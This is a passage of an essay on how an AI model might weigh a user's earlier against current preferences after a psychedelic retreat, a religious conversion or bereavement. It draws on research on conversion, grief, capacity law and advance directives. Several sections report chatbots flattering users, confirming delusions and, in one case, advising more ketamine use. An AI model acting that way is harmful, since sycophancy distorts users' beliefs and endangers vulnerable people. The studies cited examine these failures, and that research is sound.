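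Much of the older research relied on converts' memories of what they used to be like. Since then, several teams have repeatedly surveyed large groups and waited for some members to convert.

### What changes when someone converts

*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, is the most informative study about values. The researchers followed Chinese people from Hong Kong and Macau for three years. Of the 455 who were not Christian at the start, 46 were Protestant by the end, and nearly all of those 46 had no religion before. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who stayed Christian and 92 who stayed non-Christian, all of similar age, education and income.

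The converts' personality traits changed no differently from those of the other two groups, but the three groups diverged on five of the ten values in the questionnaire. Converts came to care more about tradition and benevolence, and their interest in achievement fell faster than the other groups' did. They also came to care less about conformity, perhaps because becoming a Christian in a secular society means going against the people around you. On the fifth value, power, it was the non-believers who changed.

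These effects are modest, with group membership accounting for 3.5% to 5.7% of the variation in how much people's ratings of these five values changed. For benevolence, the converts' effect size, calculated from the published statistics, was about 0.43 on the same measure as for the psychedelic studies. That is close to the 0.46 that Timmermann's team found six months after a psychedelic ceremony, although that figure was for beliefs about reality.

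The study had only 46 converts, so it could easily have missed smaller changes. The result for tradition was the largest of the five, but it is less certain because answers to the questions about tradition were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.35, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). The participants were also about 24 years old on average, so a man who was an atheist for most of his life may not follow the same pattern.

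*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2023) drew on a larger and more representative sample, using eleven waves of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. As conversion approached, converts prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. Around the time of conversion they became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable. Their well-being did not change, whereas stress and anxiety fell sharply among Hui's converts. Bleidorn's team concluded that the changes were generally small and mostly religious. They did not measure values, so their results neither support nor contradict Hui's finding about benevolence.

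American surveys suggest converts' habits may change surprisingly little. Burge (2020) analysed three panels and found that about one person in ten started or stopped calling themselves "born-again" over roughly five years. Just over half of the new born-again Christians attended church as often as before, and between 17% and 24% attended less. Between half and three-quarters did not meaningfully change their party allegiance. Some of this apparent stability may come from the method. As Burge notes, some people may misunderstand the label, and others may have changed their habits before adopting it, as the Dutch converts did.

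Most of what Daniel's assistant knows about him is therefore probably still accurate. His conversion is a reason to stop assuming that he wants arguments for atheism, but a poor reason to guess that his politics, career plans or attitude to his savings have changed. If they have, he can say so. The Dutch results also suggest that religious practice can grow before belief does, so Daniel's beliefs may still be changing even though he wants to be baptised.

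### How many converts leave

Good figures on how many converts later leave are hard to find. CARA's *How Many Catholic Converts Stay?* (2016), from a Catholic research centre at Georgetown University, says that the Church counts adults who join but does not track how many remain. Parish staff often guess that half or more leave. CARA roughly estimates that 84% of American adults who joined since 1986 still call themselves Catholic.

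CARA got this figure by comparing about 4 million recorded entries with survey data suggesting that 6% of Catholic adults, or 3.4 million people, had joined through the Church's programme for adult converts. The result is very sensitive to the 6%. The estimate would fall to about 70% if the true share were 5%, and rise to about 98% if it were 7%. Also, 72% of converts gave marriage as one of their main reasons for joining, and a Catholic spouse may well help to keep them in the Church.

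Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, followed 632 Chinese Protestants, who were believers in general rather than recent converts, and found that 188 of them (30%) had left their faith within three years. The values of those who left changed in much the same way as the values of those who stayed, except that the leavers came to care more about stimulation. Even before leaving, their beliefs and values resembled those of non-believers, so the researchers suspect that the change began long before the exit. About half of the leavers felt better at first, and the other half felt worse.

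People drop out fastest at the beginning. *The Making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, followed people who went to the movement's two-day retreats. According to a summary of the study, fewer than 25% joined for more than a week, and 5% were full-time members a year later. Most of these people never converted, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about Daniel, who has already been a Christian for eight months. It is more relevant to Ana, because strong interest at the end of a retreat can be a poor guide to what someone will be doing a year later.

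Whether a conversion lasts seems to depend partly on what other people do afterwards. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, compare two eighteenth-century preachers. John Wesley organised his converts into small societies, whereas George Whitefield mostly preached and moved on, and later lamented that his people were "a rope of sand". Baptism will probably bring Daniel further into a community that helps keep him a Christian.

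### How converts remember their earlier selves

The same essay reports that Snow spent a year and a half among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and noticed that converts retold their lives in the light of their new faith. One couple said they had only thought they were happily married. A young man who had once believed he needed no possessions said he had been blind to his own misery. Snow and Machalek call this biographical reconstruction, and it matters whenever a user tells an assistant what he used to want. The converts sometimes exaggerated or invented details, but without intending to deceive.

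Snow and Machalek conclude that conversion distorts people's memory of their past. That may be too strong as a general rule, since the group they studied, Nichiren Shoshu, was a demanding movement that expected its members to represent it at all times. But McKinnon writes in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that later studies have found the idea useful for other groups too. McKinnon adds that someone who converts and then leaves will tell another story about the same years, which is not necessarily truer than the convert's.

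Hui's team describes a 2011 study in which converts and people close to them remembered the converts becoming much more emotionally stable, outgoing, agreeable and conscientious. But when Hui's and Bleidorn's teams measured converts before and after conversion, Hui's found no such improvement and Bleidorn's found slight declines. The studies covered different people, so the discrepancy doesn't prove that memory was faulty, but it closely resembles the gap between remembered and measured change after psychedelics. It also suggests that asking Daniel's friends would not solve the problem, because they may have adopted the same story.

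Memories of religion shift in ordinary life as well. Hayward, Maselko and Meador (2012), in *Recollections of Childhood Religious Identity and Behavior*, compared what people said in early adulthood about their childhood religion with what they said in middle age, and propose that these memories change to fit a person's present outlook. Rees (2012), in *Recollections of childhood religion*, suggests why memories of identity might shift more than memories of behaviour. A man who no longer goes to church can put his childhood attendance down to his parents, but he has a harder time explaining away having once thought of himself as a believer.

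Suppose Daniel tells his assistant, "I was never really an atheist. I only asked you to argue with me because I was afraid that Christianity was true." His statement is good evidence of how he sees himself now, but weaker evidence of what he felt when he gave the instruction. If his old messages are full of cheerful, detailed arguments against God, they are probably a better guide to what he felt then.

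The old messages are imperfect evidence too. He may have written the instruction in a bad mood after an argument with a religious relative, or he may now understand something about his motives that he couldn't see then. An assistant can reasonably use the messages to establish what he said, but it shouldn't insist that they settle what he meant. None of this affects his testimony about the present, because he can misremember his atheism completely and still know that he wants to be baptised.

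### How grief usually develops

Research on grief has concentrated on distress. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues used data from a project that had enrolled older married people before any of them were widowed, which made it possible to compare each person's mood before and after the death. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health* reports four main patterns:

| Pattern | Before the death | Afterwards | Share |
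|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Little depression | Little lasting depression | 66.3% |
| Chronic depression | Depressed | Still depressed | 14.5% |
| Depressed, then improved | Depressed | Better | 10.1% |
| Chronic grief | Little depression | Lasting depression | 9.1% |

The proportions depend on how researchers sort people. In an earlier analysis, from 2002, Bonanno's team classed only 46% of people as resilient and another 11% as reacting strongly and then recovering. Most resilient people still had periods of yearning, emotional pain and intrusive thoughts, but these passed.

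The type of loss also matters. *Trajectories of prolonged grief one to six years after a natural disaster* found that 41% of bereaved survivors were resilient, about half recovered gradually from severe grief, and 11% still had severe symptoms after six years. Many of these people had been in the disaster themselves. The first interviews took place 14 months after it, so the figures don't cover the early months of grief, which Ruth is going through.

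About a quarter of Bonanno's sample were already depressed before their spouse died, so the earlier self is not always the calmer one. If Ruth wrote her retirement plan while she was nursing a dying husband, the plan may also reflect distress. Her assistant should not assume she was thinking more clearly then merely because the plan came first.

These studies measured depression and grief, but not what widows cared about. They indicate that Ruth's distress will probably ease, but don't show whether she will still want to leave the house when it does.

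### Prolonged grief disorder and the advice to wait a year

Psychiatrists now recognise prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief persists and disrupts a person's life. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, allows the diagnosis only at least twelve months after the death for adults, and at least six months after it for children and adolescents. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires at least six months, and grief that clearly exceeds what is normal in the person's culture.

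Ruth is only three months into widowhood, so she can't meet either definition, however bad she feels. Besides yearning for the dead person, the American list of symptoms includes feeling that part of oneself has died, finding life meaningless, and avoiding reminders of the loss. If Ruth wants to sell the house because she can't bear the rooms, avoidance may be part of the reason. Avoidance is ordinary in early grief and may or may not fade, and some people feel better in a new home.

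Friends and financial advisers often tell widows to make no large decisions for a year. The evidence for this rule is weak, because no good study appears to have compared widows who sold their homes early with similar widows who waited. Even a survey showing that early sellers had more regrets would be hard to interpret, since many would have sold early only because they were short of money.

The case for some delay is indirect but reasonable. Grief eases within weeks or months for most people, and Ruth will learn a good deal about her finances and living alone in that time. But this only supports waiting until those things have happened, however long that takes. The twelve-month threshold in DSM-5-TR doesn't justify a twelve-month wait either, since it is meant to keep doctors from diagnosing normal grief as an illness.

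### Does grief replace values or reveal them?

Philosophers have paid more attention than psychologists to how grief changes a person's values. In *Transformative Grief*, Jelena Markovic argues that profound grief is a transformative experience. It forces people to revise many beliefs and desires at once, changes how the whole world feels to them, and confronts them with mortality. It also requires them to revise their practical identity, the roles and commitments through which they value themselves and decide what to do. Ruth had planned her life as a wife, and many of her reasons for acting came from that role.

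Matthew Ratcliffe's *Grief Worlds* (2022) explains why this takes time. Our habits and expectations often depend on another person without our noticing. Ruth may know that her husband is dead and still buy the food he liked, or think of the spare room as his study. On Ratcliffe's account, grieving is partly finding out, one situation at a time, which possibilities have gone. This suggests that Ruth's preferences could keep changing for a while even if she is thinking clearly.

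Michael Cholbi's *Grief: A Philosophical Guide* (2021) places more weight on what grief reveals. Cholbi argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our practical identities, and that grief directs our attention to how the relationship has changed. He sees self-knowledge as the distinctive benefit of grief. Ruth might discover that she had cared about the house and retiring at 67 mainly as parts of the life she expected to share with him.

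If that is right, it can be misleading to say that Ruth's values have changed. She used to prefer staying to selling and would now prefer selling, but the same love for her husband could explain both preferences. One test is to ask what she would want if he were still alive. If she would happily keep the house and the plan, much of the change is in her circumstances. If she now feels that the plan was always too cautious and wouldn't want it even with him, her values may have changed.

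The test isn't decisive. People often idealise the dead, and the sociologist Helena Lopata found this was common among widows and called it "husband sanctification". So Ruth's present view of her marriage could be a reconstruction, like Daniel's view of his atheism. Even if she feels she is discovering what she always valued, she may partly be deciding what to value from now on.

I think Markovic and Cholbi are describing different stages more than disagreeing. Through grief, Ruth can learn that her plans depended on her husband, which reveals a value she already had. She then has to form new plans, and may form new values as she does. At three months she may well be doing both, so it is risky for an assistant to assume that she has become a different person, or that the Ruth who wrote the plan will eventually come back.

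### Comparing psychedelics, conversion and grief

| | Psychedelics | Conversion | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Hours | Often gradual, with practice increasing before conversion | The death may be sudden, but its consequences sink in over months |
| Persistence | Most measured value changes fade within a month; some changes in belief last six months | Some value changes are present at the end of a three-year study; figures on leaving are poor | Distress usually eases within months; the loss is permanent; little is known about values |
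| Chosen? | The session usually is, but its effects are only partly predictable | Largely, through repeated decisions | No |
| Influence of others | Guides and other participants, including while the person is on the drug | Fellow believers, before and after | Family and advisers, at a time when the person who used to share decisions is gone |
| Impaired thinking? | During the session; little sign of it days later | No good evidence of it | Concentration often suffers early on, but most people can still make decisions |

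The entry on impaired thinking in conversion needs some qualification. Snow and Machalek observed that converts come to explain almost everything by a single cause and resist comparing their faith with any other. This could make Daniel harder to persuade. But many people with firm political or philosophical views reason the same way, and perhaps the earlier Daniel did too when he asked for help resisting Christianity. The legal test of capacity also concerns whether a person can understand a decision, which is very different from how easily he can be persuaded.

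The evidence on how other people influence conversion is mixed. In an influential sociological theory that McKinnon discusses, close bonds with members are an important step in joining a religious movement. Yet in Hui's survey, having religious friends at the start did not predict who would convert. The survey measured this only at the start, so friendships that formed later could still have mattered.

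When Ana says her values have changed, the main uncertainty is whether the change will last. If she gave the same answers in two months, much of that uncertainty would be gone.

Daniel has lived as a Christian for eight months and has presumably made many small decisions to continue. His new commitment may not be permanent, but it is far better established than Ana's. However, he foresaw this change and asked for help against it. More evidence that his faith is sincere would not remove that difficulty, because a sincere conversion is what he was worried about.

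Ruth did not choose her loss, and her values may not have changed. Waiting could ease her distress and improve her concentration, but it will not restore the circumstances she made the plan for.

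## The case for following the user's current preferences

The simplest policy is to help Ana resign, help Daniel prepare for baptism and help Ruth sell her house, because that is what they now want. An assistant would also do this by default if its memory kept only the newest preference. The argument for it goes like this:

1. The person now present is the one who instructs the assistant and lives with the result.
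2. Adults may revise their values without anyone's permission.
3. Nobody else has better standing to judge the revision.
4. So the assistant should do as the user now asks.

### Testing the premises

The first premise gives a good reason to follow Ana's present preferences over her past ones, because the Ana of last month will never have to live without a salary or keep doing a job she no longer cares about. The reason is weaker when her present preferences conflict with her future ones, because the person who lives with the loss of $40,000 is mostly the Ana of next year, who can't give instructions yet. The present Ana speaks for her only because nobody else is better placed to. Daniel's case is easier, since baptism would do him little harm if he later lost his faith. Ruth, however, will have to live wherever she moves to, and may not be able to buy back the same house.

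The second premise is hard to deny. Freedom of religion would mean little if Daniel needed his former self's consent to convert. His old instruction complicates matters, but in it he asked for an argument and did not claim a veto. Ruth can drop her retirement plan because she made it herself. But being free to revise a value doesn't cancel obligations to other people, so Ana may still have to work out her notice.

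The third premise is about standing rather than knowledge. A financial adviser may know better than Ruth whether she can afford to stay in the house, but that doesn't give the adviser the right to decide whether she can bear to stay. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI assistant that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, even if it means well.

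The more serious alternative is to follow the preferences of Ana's earlier self. But the present Ana has at least as good a claim as her earlier self to compare the two sets of values, because only she has held both, although her memory of the old set may be unreliable.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which support only a strong presumption in favour of helping that a specific reason could outweigh. Ana's right to decide doesn't oblige everyone to help her, and a friend could refuse to drive her to the bank without claiming any authority over her. An assistant has less room to refuse, because she chose it to carry out her wishes. Refusing is also more serious when the assistant controls something she needs. Ana can write a resignation letter in ten minutes without it, but if it manages her bank account, a refusal could stop her from using her own money.

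### What the law means by capacity

The argument assumes that the user has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. It forbids treating her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help her decide have failed.

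To lack capacity under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person must be unable to do at least one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by any means.

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of the mind or brain. A temporary disturbance counts, so Ana may have been unable to sign a contract at the height of the session but able to the next day.

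The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding. Ana must therefore understand that her pay will stop and be able to take this into account. She doesn't have to give it the weight her friends would, or the weight she gave it last month. The test doesn't depend on whether her values are new. The Act also warns against unjustified assumptions based on someone's behaviour, and an assistant would be making such an assumption if it took Daniel's sudden interest in prayer as a symptom.

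Other people have a duty to work out someone's best interests only when she lacks capacity to make the decision. They must then consider her past and present wishes, and the values that would probably have influenced her decision. While Ana has capacity, the Act gives nobody the power to overrule her on the ground that she used to think differently.

An assistant can apply very little of this test through text. It can ask Ana how she will pay her rent after she resigns, and a sensible answer is some evidence that she understands the decision. It can't see whether she has slept, whether she is drunk, or whether someone beside her is telling her what to type. It also can't establish that an impairment is causing a problem. The quality of the writing doesn't settle this, because people in a manic episode can write fluently, and muddled writing may only mean that the user is tired or typing on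 a phone.

The assistant is better suited to helping someone decide. The government's notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest making sure the person is somewhere comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help her express her views. If grief has affected Ruth's concentration, the assistant could set out the costs of selling and staying on one page, and go through them as often as she likes.

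### Passing preferences and ordinary noise

One objection is that Ana's new preference may not last, since most of the value changes researchers have measured after psychedelics faded within a month. A defender of current preferences can reply that people often act on short-lived interests, and nobody has to prove that an interest in accountancy will last before enrolling on a course. An assistant that demands such proof only from converts and people back from retreats is penalising them for being unusual.

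This is a good reply to a general distrust of new values, but it doesn't help much with a gift that Ana can't take back. Under the first premise, whoever lives with the result has a claim, and that includes Ana a year from now. The assistant can avoid penalising unusual people by basing its caution on how much damage a choice would do if the preference didn't last. It would then be as careful with an accountant who wanted to put $40,000 into a friend's restaurant as with Ana.

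Preferences also vary for no particular reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people reverse a moral choice within days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions over about two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

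On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained AI models to predict each person's choices, and one kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

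Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in preferences, such as those from more experience and reflection, from illegitimate ones, such as those from tiredness or wandering attention. They think AI systems should follow only the legitimate changes, but they found that choices alone are often not enough to distinguish the two. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or may have worked out what they cared about, and their answers would look the same either way. The researchers conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

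An assistant has an advantage over a survey because it can ask for reasons. It can also judge roughly where noise is likely. Daniel's eight months as a Christian are not noise. Ana's wish to resign probably isn't either, because noise mostly tips close decisions, and a month ago her decision would not have been close. But the $40,000 figure might have been $25,000 on another day. Ruth has serious considerations on both sides, and the participants were least consistent in cases like hers, so it would be worth asking her again next week.

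The study covered only days and the patients were imaginary, so it can't show how much a widow's preferences about her own home vary. Noise also affects earlier preferences, so if Ruth's answer this week is partly due to chance, the retirement age she chose years ago may have been too.

### When someone else gains from the change

The retreat centre would gain $40,000 from a preference that Ana's week there may have produced. English courts have long applied the doctrine of undue influence to similar gifts. In one case, Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood and gave it her property, then left and sued to get it back. In February 1887, The Spectator reported that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent and fully aware of what she had done, and that the trial judge had found no undue influence. Later that year, the Court of Appeal held that she could have recovered what remained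 of the money if she had not waited so long.

A person can therefore understand a gift and still be under influence when making it. The recipient need not have behaved badly either. Sir Martin Nourse quoted the Allcard court on this point in a 2002 judgment published by BAILII, a free online library of British and Irish law. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises another case, in which the recipient objected that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing and that the giver's own solicitor had advised him. She still lost, and the court held that influence presumed from a relationship of trust should not work against the giver when ordinary motives can't explain the gift.

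A defender of current preferences could rightly point out that universities and charities also encourage the feelings that lead people to give them money, so the centre's gain alone can't disqualify Ana's wish. Courts also look for a relationship of trust and a gift too large for gratitude or ordinary generosity to explain. Ana trusted the staff while she was on a powerful drug, and $40,000 is a lot to give after one week. It is uncertain whether a court would presume influence from so short a stay, but an assistant doesn't need a court's level of proof to suggest that she first talk to somebody unconnected with the centre.

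The doctrine also does not justify a general suspicion of converts. A court can undo a gift without deciding whether the giver's faith was sincere. Similarly, the centre's interest is a reason to look closely at the transfer, but a poor reason to question Ana's resignation unless the centre has offered her work. The doctrine gives no reason to question Daniel's baptism, since nobody has asked him to pay for it. It would be relevant to Ruth if the relative urging her to sell the house also hoped to buy it.

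### When the assistant has strengthened the change

The assistant may itself have made Ana more certain through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

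One possible reason is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper. These experiments were about quarrels, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes similar results for political opinions, which became more extreme and more certain after sycophantic conversations.

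Sycophancy may be especially common in conversations about spirituality. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality. It found sycophancy twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling a user that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call."

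The 38% may be too high. The classifier partly measured willingness to challenge the user, so it could have counted some replies that merely accepted a person's faith. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, also did better than its predecessors when Anthropic tested it on conversations that had previously gone badly.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Its simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true claim and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one. She assumes that the chatbot picks at random, so each message multiplies her odds in favour of the claim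 it supports by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. If messages for the false claim outnumber those against it by twelve, her odds in favour of it become 1.5¹², about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure that it is true.

An impartial chatbot rarely produces such a run. A sycophantic one does so more often, because it chooses evidence that supports whatever she has just said, which pushes her next opinion further the same way. Forbidding it to lie helps but doesn't solve the problem. When she voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her 64% of the time (1 − 3/5 × 3/5), and a truthful sycophant will always show her one that does. An impartial chatbot would give her support only 40% of the time. Even simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic remained vulnerable.

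The simulated user hears from nobody else, which makes the model bleaker than most people's lives. The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, shows the difference. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and in the long exchange that followed it persuaded him that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities in two countries. He became less certain when nobody replied, and he stopped believing in the discovery after a different chatbot told him it was impossible.

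Some cases are closer to Ana's. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. One user talked about many things, including the psychedelic DMT, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.

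The researchers chose those 19 people because something had gone wrong, so their logs can't show how often it does. Sharma and colleagues provide a better estimate: in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed that users were prophets or other chosen figures. For *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why*, Craig (2026) interviewed Columbia psychiatrists who found that chatbots praised delusions in about half of their tests. The psychiatrists see no reason to think that chatbot use alone causes psychosis, so the user's vulnerability may matter too.

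If Ana has spent five days discussing the retreat with the assistant and it has praised every plan, it may have contributed to her confidence. It should then raise the considerations it left out, such as how many months of rent $40,000 would cover. But its influence on her confidence wouldn't show that her new values are delusions or that the assistant gave them to her.

Falling back on the user's earlier preferences would be a mistake, because the assistant may have strengthened those too. Ana spent a year planning her savings with her assistant, and it may have praised her caution just as readily. Daniel's assistant may have praised every argument he made against God.

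### Can a value's origin discredit it?

The retreat centre and the sycophantic assistant raise the suspicion that a value with a bad enough history shouldn't count. But nobody chooses their upbringing. If Ana's parents worried about money, she may have learned to care about financial security long before she could judge whether it deserved so much of her attention. If an unchosen cause were enough to discredit a value, this one would be discredited too, and the assistant would have no earlier values to protect.

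How someone came to hold a belief can discredit it. If Ana thinks the centre will close next month only because its director said so, and the director tells every guest the same thing, she has little reason to believe it. A new concern for community over career can't be checked in the same way, but its history can undermine it indirectly, if it turns out to rest on a doubtful belief or if Ana herself disowns it once she learns how it arose.

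An assistant could therefore tell Ana what it knows about how her preference arose and see whether she keeps it. If she learned that staff ask every guest for money on the last night, she might feel used and decide not to give. Or she might say she had guessed this and still wants to give, in which case the way her preference arose would be a weaker reason not to follow it.

Someone whom a group has taught to dismiss all criticism would easily pass this test, so the standard should be whether the process left the person able to reconsider. An 1893 law report on uniset.ca describes a wealthy man with epilepsy whose paid companion converted him to a strict sect. He then lived in seclusion with the companion for his last seven years and handed over nearly all his fortune. Ana, by contrast, has been home for five days and can phone anyone she likes. By this standard, a very strict upbringing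 could discredit a value more than a week at a retreat does.

An assistant will seldom know enough to decide such questions. Sharma's team found conversations in which Claude had distorted users' beliefs and actions, but detected none in which it had actually distorted their value judgments. They warn that this may still have happened, since a transcript rarely shows what a person's own values are. If researchers with 1.5 million conversations couldn't identify an inauthentic value, an assistant should be slow to tell Daniel that a value he holds isn't really his own.

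### Agreeing with users and respecting their authority

An assistant can follow Ana's current preferences without agreeing with them. Respecting her authority means letting her make the choice, whether or not the assistant thinks it is a good one. For example, it could tell her that the gift looks too large and then draft the letter she asked for. If it admired her plan and sent the resignation letter before she had decided to send it, it would be agreeing with her but not respecting her authority.

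*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, says that models come to treat emotional support as endorsement when human raters reward affirmation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *FIGS*, using simulated users who pressed an assistant to agree with them over five messages. In the paper's running example, a team lead wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A good reply acknowledges the frustration, says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent, drafts a factual complaint and lets the team lead decide whether to send it.

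Eight recent models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios meant to provoke sycophancy. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed while they were building the test. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but their replies became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its rate of failing to respond properly to what users had shared rose from 5.5% to 42%. With a prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth, its sycophancy rate was 25% and its replies did not become colder.

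The models almost never tried to take the decision away from the user, although Pulipaka and colleagues call the cold replies a "paternalism trap". That is mildly reassuring for Ana, but the simulated conversations contained only text, so they don't show what a model would do if it could block a bank transfer.

Making an assistant less deferential to users may have another drawback. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that prompts that made models less likely to adopt a user's mistaken answer also made them less likely to accept a correction from a textbook or an expert. The test used factual questions, so it is only suggestive here. But if the same happens with personal information, an assistant built to be less deferential might also discount Daniel's account of what he now believes.

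The assistant can explain the baptism service to Daniel and help him choose readings without saying whether God exists. If he asks what it thinks of the arguments, it can answer honestly and keep helping. It can tell Ana plainly that she hasn't said how she will pay her rent and still draft the letter. She may find this less pleasant than praise, but she is still free to ignore it.

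## The case for following earlier preferences: advance directives and Ulysses contracts

Courts and doctors normally follow what a competent adult wants now. They give weight to her earlier wishes mainly through an advance directive, the instructions she gave for a time when she might be unable to decide. Doctors have little difficulty following a directive when the patient is unconscious, because she has no present wishes that conflict with it. The decision is much harder when she is awake and content but wants something she once refused. Some philosophers would still hold her to the directive, and their arguments are the best available for having an AI assistant follow a user's earlier preferences.

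### Margo and the Jehovah's Witness

The best-known of these patients is Margo, who appears in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. She has Alzheimer's disease, and *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* quotes a description of her as "carefree, always cheerful". Suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, she signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever developed the disease. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

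Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in things we do because we enjoy them, from critical interests, which are in things that make our lives better or worse as a whole. Bae illustrates the first kind with golf in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. People who don't enjoy golf aren't making a mistake, and their lives are no worse without it. We can be wrong about our critical interests, which might include being a good parent. Margo's pleasure in her days is experiential, while her earlier wish about how her life should end was critical. Dworkin ranks critical interests higher, and he thinks Margo still has hers even though she has forgotten it.

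Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already reached a similar conclusion from the value of autonomy. One common reason for letting people run their own lives is that they usually know best what is good for them. This reason gives old directives little authority, because people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances they have never experienced. But Dworkin doesn't think this can be the main reason, since we also let people do things they believe are bad for them, such as smoking. He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. A person who cares how her life ends therefore has good reason to decide in advance.

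Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, Dworkin says, doctors should give him the blood, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made him need blood also deranged him, and he demands a transfusion in that state, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. He wants the blood in both cases, but he has the capacity to change his mind only in the first. For Dworkin, then, an earlier decision binds only if the person did not reverse it "while he was still in charge of his own life".

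Dworkin's theory favors the values Daniel holds after his conversion over his old instruction. Daniel was competent when he became a Christian, so his conversion was a new exercise of the same autonomy that gave the instruction its authority.

A sharp break with the past may be a reason to check someone's capacity for autonomy, but it can't be enough to show that he has lost it. Dworkin does write that a demented person has perhaps lost this capacity if his choices are radically discontinuous with his earlier values, which, taken alone, would disqualify every convert. But by this capacity he means the ability to see particular decisions as part of a life organised around one's convictions, and Daniel can explain his baptism in those terms.

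### Two replies to Dworkin

Dresser (1995) argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death. Antibiotics would give Margo more of a life she likes. If she dies of pneumonia, she loses that life for the sake of a plan she no longer remembers.

Dworkin's defenders can answer that Margo wrote the document because she expected to be content and didn't want her life to end that way. That answer has some force if she really did foresee being content. But many people who fear dementia imagine misery, and a directive written to avoid misery gives little guidance on how to treat a happy patient. Dresser's reply is also stronger the more the directive would harm the patient now. It has much more force against a refusal of antibiotics than against, say, a request to keep taking Margo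 to concerts she no longer follows.

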